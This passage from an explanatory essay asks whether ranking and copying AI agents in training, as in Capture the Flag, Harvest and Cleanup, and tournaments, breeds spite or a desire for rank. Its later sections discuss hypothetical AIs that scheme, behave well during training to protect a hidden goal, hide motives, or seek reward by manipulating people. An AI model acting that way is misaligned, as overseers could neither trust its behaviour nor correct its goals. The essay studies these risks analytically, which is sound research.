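A plausible reason for the order is that a beginner first has to learn to find the flag, so a large reward for picking it up is useful. Once every agent can do that, games may depend more on which team stops the other from scoring. The best reward can therefore change as the learner improves, even though the designer's goal stays the same.

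The evidence for this explanation is limited. The published curves show the relative sizes of three of the 13 weights, so part of a rise could come from other weights falling. Inherited weights can also spread by luck, and none of the comparison runs copied agents at random to show how much the weights drift without selection on winning.

### What the evolved rewards added

One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the evolved rewards. Two versions of the system both used population-based training and the same simpler network. One learned from the standard game points, and the other from rewards that the outer loop adjusted. Jaderberg and colleagues tested both on maps the agents hadn't seen, without opponents, where two copies of the same agent tried to capture as many flags as possible together.

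| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with standard points | 9 |
| Scripted bot | 14 |
| Population-based training with standard points | 14 |
| Evolved rewards, simpler network | 23 |
| Evolved rewards, full network | 37 |
| Full network trained on this task alone | 44 |

Evolving the rewards raised the score from 14 to 23. The full network, which also processes information on a slower timescale, raised it to 37. Both gains came in a test with nobody to tag or defend against, so aggression towards opponents can't explain them. An agent trained to win against others became good at a shared task, though not quite as good as one trained only on that task.

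In the full game, an agent trained by self-play with the standard points never reached the level of strong human players. The complete system overtook those players after roughly 180,000 games. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, since the complete system also had a population and a better network.

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in tournaments with and against the agents. They didn't know which kinds of agent they were playing with and couldn't talk to their teammates. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, even though selection on winning had increased the agents' reward for tagging opponents.

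Two professional games testers tried to find the agents' weaknesses. On a fixed, complicated map, they could win consistently after six hours of practice by working out the agents' favourite routes and coordinating their attacks to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time, even after a total of twelve hours of practice.

Faster reactions explain part of the agents' advantage. The agents hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48% for people, and responded to a new opponent in about a quarter of a second, less than half the time people took. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) also tested agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players still won only 21% of games against them.

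### When an opponent's setback is a reward

Tagging helps a team win by delaying an opponent or making them drop the flag. But the inner loop rewarded the agent for the tag itself, whether or not it affected the result. An agent whose team was ten flags ahead with five seconds left still got a reward for another tag. In this sense, setbacks to opponents were rewarding in themselves, and the outer loop increased the reward for them.

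A penalty for opponents' captures brings the internal reward closer to the difference in flags, which decides the game. Under the standard points, a capture gives the scorer 6 points and the teammate 5, and takes nothing from the other team. If each team captures once, all four players gain points, although neither team is any closer to winning. Players rewarded only with these points could therefore benefit from a game in which nobody defends, and the penalty reduces that benefit.

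Selection in the earlier economic model similarly favoured firms whose objective was their own profit minus part of their rival's. But those firms gave up profits they could both have earned. Capture the Flag is zero-sum, so caring about the lead is the same as caring about winning, and the outer loop was correcting a reward that had left out half of the objective.

The researchers had decided in advance that tagging opponents was good and that opponents' captures were bad. Multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 can't change its sign, so selection could change only how much each event counted. None of the 13 events was a rise in the agent's rating or a fall in another agent's, so the outer loop couldn't give the agent a direct internal reward for rank.

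Some of the rewards encouraged an agent to help its rivals. Every agent began with a reward for its teammate's captures, even though the teammate was another member of the population and might later compete with it for a place. This caused no conflict within a game, because a win raised both teammates' ratings and a loss lowered both. An agent couldn't lower its teammate's rating by sabotage without also lowering its own.

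### Rewards selected for one agent or for the group

Testing whether selection would favour harming others at a cost requires a game with more room for spite. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved rewards in two such games. In each game, five players drawn from a population of 50 collected apples worth one point each.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. Everyone does better if they all leave some apples unpicked, but each player gains by taking them before the others do. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a reservoir and stops apples from growing. Players have to leave the apple field to clean the reservoir, and they get no reward for it.

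Players in both games could also tag each other. Tagging took 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the victim, so it was spiteful by the payoff definition unless the tagger benefited later. The researchers included it because people can use punishment to discourage free-riding.

Each agent learned from its points plus an internal reward that depended on how well all five players had recently done. A small network with two hidden units calculated this reward:

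internal reward = v₁ × h₁ + v₂ × h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ combine the players' recent points, counting older points less, and are never negative. The outer loop could change a weight by adding or subtracting 0.1. Unlike the multiplications in Capture the Flag, this could turn a reward for others' success into a penalty.

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of selecting these reward networks. In the individual version, each agent had its own reward network, and the outer loop used the agent's own points to select the agent and its reward network together. In the shared version, reward networks formed a separate population, and all five players in a game used the same one. The outer loop then used the players' total points to select reward networks, and each player's own points to select the networks that chose actions.

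Suppose that in one game of Cleanup, one player spends its time cleaning, which lets the other four gather five apples each. The cleaner gets no apples, so selection on individual points works against the internal reward that led it to clean. Selection on the group's points credits the shared reward with all 20 apples.

The researchers also varied how agents were matched. Some populations played with random partners. In others, the trainer grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so cooperators mostly played with each other. Cooperation then benefits other cooperators, much as it does when relatives or copies meet.

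| Rewards | Partners | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| Points only | Similarly cooperative | No better | No better |
| Individual internal rewards | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual internal rewards | Similarly cooperative | Very good | Very good |
| Shared internal rewards | Random | Very good | Very good |

The numbers are the total points of all five players in a game. In Harvest, the players score 400 if they all pick apples as fast as they can. The shared rewards did about as well as a reward that researchers designed by hand to make agents dislike inequality.

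Wang and colleagues concluded that individual reward networks tended to be "evolved selfishly" when agents met at random. This fits the theory, since individual selection gives a reward network no credit for the apples that other players gather. But agents could evolve cooperative rewards under individual selection if cooperators met each other often enough. Grouping the agents without giving them internal rewards didn't help, perhaps because each agent still learned in the inner loop to avoid cleaning that brought it no reward.

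The comparison between individual and shared rewards changes more than the selection rule. In the shared version, all five players also learn from the same reward, so no player has a more selfish one than the others. Sharing alone may explain part of the improvement. To separate the effects, researchers could let players share a reward network but select it by one player's points, or give players separate networks and select them by the group's points.

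### Did individual selection favour spite?

Agents in Harvest tagged each other more with individual reward networks than with the most successful kind of shared network. The threshold for small populations gives some idea of how selection on individual points would affect tagging. The tagger loses 1 point, and a random victim loses 50. If 50 agents are competing for places, the other 49 lose an average of 50/49, or about 1.02 points each. The tagger gains only 0.02 points on its average rival, and in a population of 52 it would fall behind.

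If the five players in a game had competed only with each other for places, the same tag would have lowered the average rival's score by 12.5 points, and selection would have favoured it strongly. When selection acts on the group's points instead, a tag lowers them by 51.

So the small-population effect was probably too weak to explain the extra tagging. An agent might tag others to keep them away from its apples and so get more points. The agents could also have been punishing players who took too much. Counting tags doesn't show which explanation is right.

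Group selection didn't always keep tagging low either. Wang and colleagues tried another kind of shared network, which used the points players expected to get soon instead of the points they had recently received. Agents with these networks tagged each other more in Harvest, and their training was less stable. The researchers suggested that the rewards helped little until the agents had learned to predict their future points well.

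The successful shared rewards also differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two weights, v₂, was close to zero, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as a simple reward for other players' success. In Harvest, both weights were large but had opposite signs. Since h₁ and h₂ generally rose with the players' recent points, one part of the internal reward increased when players were doing well and the other decreased. The researchers thought this more complicated reward might discourage agents from taking too many apples.

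Selection for the good of the group had therefore produced a reward that fell when players made gains. Such a reward can help everyone gather more in a game where picking too quickly destroys the supply.

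## Does selection on rank produce agents that want rank?

As the outer loop copied winners in Capture the Flag, the agents' internal reward for tagging opponents doubled. That doesn't mean the agents cared about their place among the thirty. An argument that selection on rank makes agents want rank, or makes them spiteful, needs six premises:

1. The trainer copies agents because of their standing relative to others.
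2. Agents can affect one another's standing.
3. Harming a rival pays, because the population is small or because an agent can choose its victim.
4. Agents differ in how much they want rank or want to do harm, and copies inherit the difference.
5. Under the reward they train on, agents with the motive do better than agents that are merely skilled.
6. The motive lasts after training, when nobody ranks the agent.

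If one of the first five is false, agents may still become competitive for another reason. If only the last is false, the motive disappears when training ends.

### Who does the copying

The argument that selection on rank produces agents that want rank doesn't apply to the published version of AlphaStar's league, because Vinyals and colleagues never overwrote a weak learner with a strong one. The league is evidence that a trainer can produce very strong competitors without copying winners.

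Selection can also happen after training, when people choose which AI systems to use. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to *The Selfish Machine*, an essay by one of his critics, he argues that competition among companies and militaries already exposes AI systems to natural selection, which will make them selfish and hungry for dominance, like other evolved creatures.

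*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret would be an example, even if it helped only because its users asked. An AI can be selfish in this sense without wanting influence, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Hendrycks's argument could therefore be right about which AIs spread even if none of them wants to outrank the others.

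His critic also wrote a paper-length reply with the philosopher Simon Friederich, again called *The Selfish Machine*. It accepts that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions, so aliens that had evolved would plausibly share human vices such as a hunger for power. It notes that optimists about AI think the analogy fails here, because people build AIs and can choose to copy the obedient ones.

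How reassuring this is depends on what people select for. If a company keeps whichever trading agent earns the most at its competitors' expense, people are doing the selecting, but the surviving agents could be just as ruthless.

### When harm can pay

Even when a trainer copies agents by rank, the agents may have no way to affect one another's scores. In population-based training on Atari, for example, Jaderberg and colleagues scored each worker on its own games.

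Tournaments are different. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld discusses them in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. People submit strategies for a game such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and the organiser rewards those at the top of the ranking. Suppose a player occasionally gets a chance to make its opponent lose 100 points, without the opponent noticing and without changing its own score. A player that only wanted points would have no reason to do this, but one that wanted a high ranking should always do it, even if it had to give up a few points of its own.

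Oesterheld expects this incentive to shrink as more people enter, because a random opponent is then less likely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place and they can recognise each other, their games against each other are effectively zero-sum, however many others enter. He guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to harm an opponent without giving up many points themselves.

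His solution is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Each strategy plays only against the other group, and the organiser ranks it only against its own group. An agent in the berry field that tramples someone's bushes would then lose a berry without rising in rank, because its victim is ranked in the other group.

A trainer could split a population of agents in the same way. Each agent would meet about half as many opponents, so its score would measure its ability less reliably. In a public tournament, outsiders can also merge the two rankings and restore the incentive. That is less of a problem in training, where the trainer uses only its own ranking to choose which agents to copy.

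Agents in Capture the Flag can affect each other, but they have almost no opportunity to harm opponents in ways that also hurt themselves, because one team's win is always the other's loss.

The table applies the first four premises to six cases. "Costly harm" means giving up some of one's own score to lower a rival's by more.

| Case | Does rank decide copying? | Can agents affect each other's standing? | Can costly harm pay? | Can copies inherit a motive? |
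|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with a fixed yardstick | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the members have any |
| Population-based training on Atari | Yes, under truncation | No | No | Yes, in the weights |
| Capture the Flag | Yes | Yes, by winning | Hardly ever | Yes, in the weights and internal rewards |
| AlphaStar's league, published version | No | Yes, by winning | No, since there are no places to gain | No learner inherits from a winner |
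| Language-model donor game with punishment | Yes, the top half survive | Yes | Only against a well-chosen rival | Partly, through written advice |
| Oesterheld's prisoner's dilemma tournament for prompts | No, the top entrant wins a prize | Yes | Rarely | No |

Punishment in the donor game destroyed only two units for each unit the punisher gave up. Punishing a random rival in a group of 12 agents would have to destroy more than 11 units for each unit given up to improve the punisher's standing relative to the others.

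None of these cases clearly meets all four premises. The closest in the earlier sections is the version of Harvest, the apple-picking game, in which each agent had its own reward network. The inherited rewards there could penalize an agent for other players' gains. But tagging only just passed the small-population threshold, and the extra tagging had other possible explanations.

### What a copy inherits

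The exploit step in population-based training copies learned weights, so a motive that one agent has just acquired can pass to another immediately. In this respect, a new motive has a better chance of spreading than it would under natural selection.

It is less clear that the agents would differ in any motive for rank. The random changes in Capture the Flag affected only the reward weights and hyperparameters. Any other difference between two agents' motives had to come from their initial network weights or their experience in training. Jaderberg and colleagues listed the difficulty of maintaining diversity in a population as a limitation of their method. As the descendants of a few agents take over, the population has fewer distinct motives for selection to act on.

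An agent also needs some way to represent what it wants. The Capture the Flag agents received the pixels on their screens, their previous action and their previous reward. They didn't receive their ratings, and nothing in the game showed that the trainer was copying agents. They could have learned to want to beat their current opponents, but they could hardly have learned to want the highest rating in the population of thirty agents.

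Language models are different because they can read about the contest they are in. The donor-game agents' instructions included the rule that the best-performing half would survive. A language model's training text may also include a lot about people who want to be first, so the model doesn't need selection in a population to pick up that idea.

### Evolution or engineering

Some critics reject the comparison with evolution altogether. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steve Byrnes opposes a three-part analogy between evolution and the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. First, an outer search, such as gradient descent, finds an inner algorithm, as evolution found the human brain. Second, the outer search does most of the design work, so people are unsure how the inner algorithm works. Third,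 the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself and doesn't need the outer search to keep running.

Byrnes doubts that anyone will develop AGI in a way that has all three features. He prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, and a person's learning to the training of a model. Evolution has no counterpart in this comparison because engineers write the code themselves. He points out that people invented the well-known learning algorithms and wrote all of AlphaStar's, except perhaps the values of some settings.

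He accepts that automated searches may tune such settings, and much of population-based training does this. In Capture the Flag, the researchers wrote the learning rule, chose the 13 events that could carry a reward and decided which were good or bad. Natural selection had no designer to rule out a reward for a rival's misfortune. But the exploit step in population-based training also copies trained weights, which makes it more like breeding than tuning a setting.

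Byrnes's argument is about who designs the learning algorithm, so it leaves open whether a competitive agent would want to win for its own sake or as a means to something else. He expects serious difficulties with what AI systems end up wanting under either account, and he doesn't claim that engineering makes motives easy to control.

### Copying against learning

Even if agents differ in a motive that their copies inherit, selection favors the motive only if it improves results beyond what skill alone achieves. It can't do this in a two-player zero-sum game, because an agent that wants a lead and an agent that wants to win choose the same moves. There, the motive could spread only by luck, if a skilled agent happened to have it.

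In a general-sum game, copying agents by rank makes the most difference when the trainer rewards each agent for its own points. As with the workers and saboteurs earlier, learning then discourages agents from giving up points to harm others, while copying by rank may favour agents that do.

Capture the Flag gives some idea of how often copying gets a say. Jaderberg and colleagues trained their agents for 2 billion steps, with 4,500 steps in a game. They updated an agent's weights after every 32 stretches of play, each 100 steps long, and after each change to its rewards or settings the agent had to play 1,000 games before the next. If the 2 billion steps are for each agent,

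games per agent = 2,000,000,000 / 4,500 ≈ 450,000

copying rounds per agent ≤ 450,000 / 1,000 = 450

weight updates per agent = 2,000,000,000 / 3,200 = 625,000

That gives about 1,400 weight updates for each chance to copy. The study doesn't specify whether "approximately 450K games" is the number per agent, but the arithmetic fits that reading. If it were the total for the population, with four of the 30 agents in each game, each agent would have played about 60,000 games and had at most 60 chances to copy.

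Natural selection has had far more than 450 generations. In that few rounds, copying alone is unlikely to build a complicated new motive step by step, but it could easily spread one that some agent already had. By the earlier estimate, a single lineage could take over a population of 40 workers in seven or eight rounds.

The more serious obstacle is what happens in the 1,400 updates between rounds. Suppose a habit of harming rivals has strength z, averaged over the population, and its standard deviation is s. Let ρ be the correlation between the habit and an agent's score in the ranking. Overwriting the bottom fifth of agents with copies of the top fifth raises the average strength by about 0.56 × ρ × s. If learning then removes a fraction d of the habit before the next round, the two effects balance when the strength just after copying is

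z = 0.56 × ρ × s / d

With a correlation of 0.2, the results are:

| Share of the habit that learning removes between rounds | Average strength of the habit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 standard deviations |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 11 |

This simplified model uses invented numbers and assumes that the agents stay as varied as they were at the start, which copying tends to prevent. It does show that the fifth premise depends on how strongly the reward discourages a harmful habit. Selection on rank can maintain the habit if the reward barely discourages it, but a reward that clearly discourages it will keep it weak. Copying can sometimes outweigh the reward, as it did when Krueger and colleagues' outer loop favoured cooperation that the inner loop discouraged.

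### When copies meet

In a population of 30 networks that regularly copy each other, an agent can often meet its own clones, which rarely happens to an animal in a large wild population. An agent with a harmful habit then does some of the damage to agents that share the habit.

The matchmaking in Capture the Flag may have made meetings between an agent and its copy more common, because the trainer was more likely to match agents of similar skill, and a copy starts out as skilled as the original. Suppose one agent has just been copied, so that two of the 30 share a habit, and the other 28 are spread evenly between agents it would beat 10% of the time and agents it would beat 90% of the time. The copy would fill about 3.4% of the other places in the agent's games under random matching, and about 6.5% under the skill-based rule.

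By the earlier formula for relatedness, this changes r from about −0.034 to −0.002, which removes nearly all of the incentive that a small population gives an agent to harm a random opponent. With several copies in the population, r could become positive, and selection would then favour some restraint in harming opponents.

This is an untested inference from the matchmaking rule. It assumes that ratings catch up quickly after copying and that the other agents differ widely in skill. If all 30 were equally good, matching by skill would be the same as matching at random. Capture the Flag also gives agents little scope to harm others at a loss to themselves, so the effect would matter more in a general-sum game that used the same rule.

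Skill-based matching could also make spite more advantageous. It matches agents with rivals ranked just above and below them, and under truncation those are the rivals an agent near the cut-off would benefit from harming. Which effect is larger would depend on how many close rivals are copies.

### Wanting harm, wanting rank, or neither

Behaviour that raises an agent's rank isn't evidence that the agent wants rank. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite by motive instead of by payoff. An agent is spiteful in this sense if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. An agent that tramples a rival's bushes only to get ahead doesn't have this motive, although its behaviour is spiteful by the payoff definition.

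They describe several ways that training might produce such a motive. If a trainer selects whichever agent scores highest, an agent can improve its chances by harming the others, so wanting to harm them directly helps it get selected. A spiteful agent may also do well because others give in to its demands, believing that it will fight however much it harms itself, much as a rival made way for the firm that wanted a lead. A model that imitates people may learn spite from those who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Spite could also arise because a useful motive generalises badly. For example, an agent that learned to deter attacks might come to want revenge.

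Choosing the highest scorer is the only one of these that needs a ranking. It explains why harmful behaviour would succeed, but an agent could behave this way without valuing harm for its own sake. Macé and colleagues separately mention another motive that could make conflict worse, excessive concern for honour or status, which is closer to wanting rank.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025. It addresses the gap between behaviour and motive through the question of which patterns of thinking lead an AI to act, during training, in ways that cause those patterns to survive into the finished system. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, which one of them wrote later, describes three prominent answers. The last two columns of the table apply these answers to the berry field.

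| Pattern | What it wants | Why it tramples in training | What it might do when nobody ranks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | To be selected, or something close to that, such as reward | Trampling raises its rank, which gets it copied | Look for other ways to come out ahead |
| Schemer | Some long-term goal, which could be almost anything | Being copied lets it pursue the goal later | Pursue the goal, and compete only if that helps |
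| Kludge | A mixture of things that led to success in training | It came to like flattening other agents' bushes | Trample in places that look like the berry field |

If a fitness-seeker wants rank itself, its competitiveness is terminal, while a schemer's is instrumental. A kludge can have a terminal desire to do harm without any interest in rank. If there is one best way to get selected, all three behave the same way in training, so a trainer who looks only at the ranking can't tell which one was selected.

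The follow-up post makes a similar point about models that cheat on tests. A model that wanted reward itself might find new ways to get it as it became more capable, including manipulating people. A model with a collection of narrow habits would be unlikely to pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently.

The rewards in Capture the Flag look most like the parts of a kludge. None of them was for an agent's rating, and an agent could pursue them all without knowing that a ranking existed.

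The post also concedes that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, a gap that a critic called Habryka had pointed out. Such reflection might turn out to be the main influence on those motives. An agent that noticed it was competing out of habit might decide to stop, or might decide that it did want to win.

Human evolution doesn't settle the question either. Some people argue that AIs won't want what their training selects for, because humans don't want what evolution selected them for. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so it is a poor analogy for a loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The objection is weaker for a population that a trainer ranks on purpose, because the trainer has chosen what to select for, but that choice doesn't make the agents want a higher rank.

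### After the ranking stops

A motive in an agent's weights remains after the trainer stops ranking. Macé and colleagues expect preferences to last longer than other parts of an agent's behaviour, because agents generally try to protect what they want.

In the first of two accounts of how training shapes a final goal, training is highly path-dependent, so what happens early has lasting effects. An agent picks up various motives that earn reward, and some of these become a stable goal. Once the agent understands its training, it may behave well just to protect that goal. An early period of selection on rank could then strongly affect the final goal. But to prevent the damage, developers would have to predict which motives the ranking produces and what kind of goal those motives become.

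If training is not very path-dependent, the result depends mostly on the objective and the kinds of solution networks tend to learn. Further training without a ranking should then weaken a motive for rank, unless the agent has learned to hide it. Macé and colleagues don't claim to know which account is right.

A harmful motive can also survive training because the agent never acts on it there. Suppose two agents cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If neither betrays the other, the punishment never happens, so training cannot make it milder. The first partner to make a mistake after training would face the full punishment.

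The opponent-free test in Capture the Flag gives a little evidence about how the agents behave outside the contest. They kept capturing flags with nobody to beat, as expected from their internal rewards. Those with the simpler network captured about three-quarters as many as the same kind of network trained only on that task. But because the test included no rivals, it can't show whether the agents would have harmed one for no benefit.

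A better test would put agents from a ranked population into an unranked general-sum game where they lose points by harming others. The comparison group would come from a population with the same rewards and the same amount of copying, but with the copied agents chosen at random. If only the ranked agents gave up points to harm others, selection on rank would be the likely cause. Offering them a choice between more points and a bigger lead would help show whether they wanted harm or rank.

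Macé and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the risk by selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance, rewarding agents for helping others, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities. Selecting on absolute performance only partly helps if the trainer fills empty places with copies of the survivors, as the berry field example showed.

They aren't confident that developers can make misaligned AIs less spiteful, and one of their open questions is how strongly ordinary training encourages spite. An AI that others see as less spiteful might also get worse deals from ruthless competitors, though they expect this effect to be fairly small.

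Selection on rank may also resume after training. The follow-up on the behavioural selection model predicts that cultural processes will shape AIs' motives during deployment, particularly if copies of a model become better at communicating, remembering and controlling their own learning. If those copies began imitating whichever copy seemed most successful, they would be selecting on rank.
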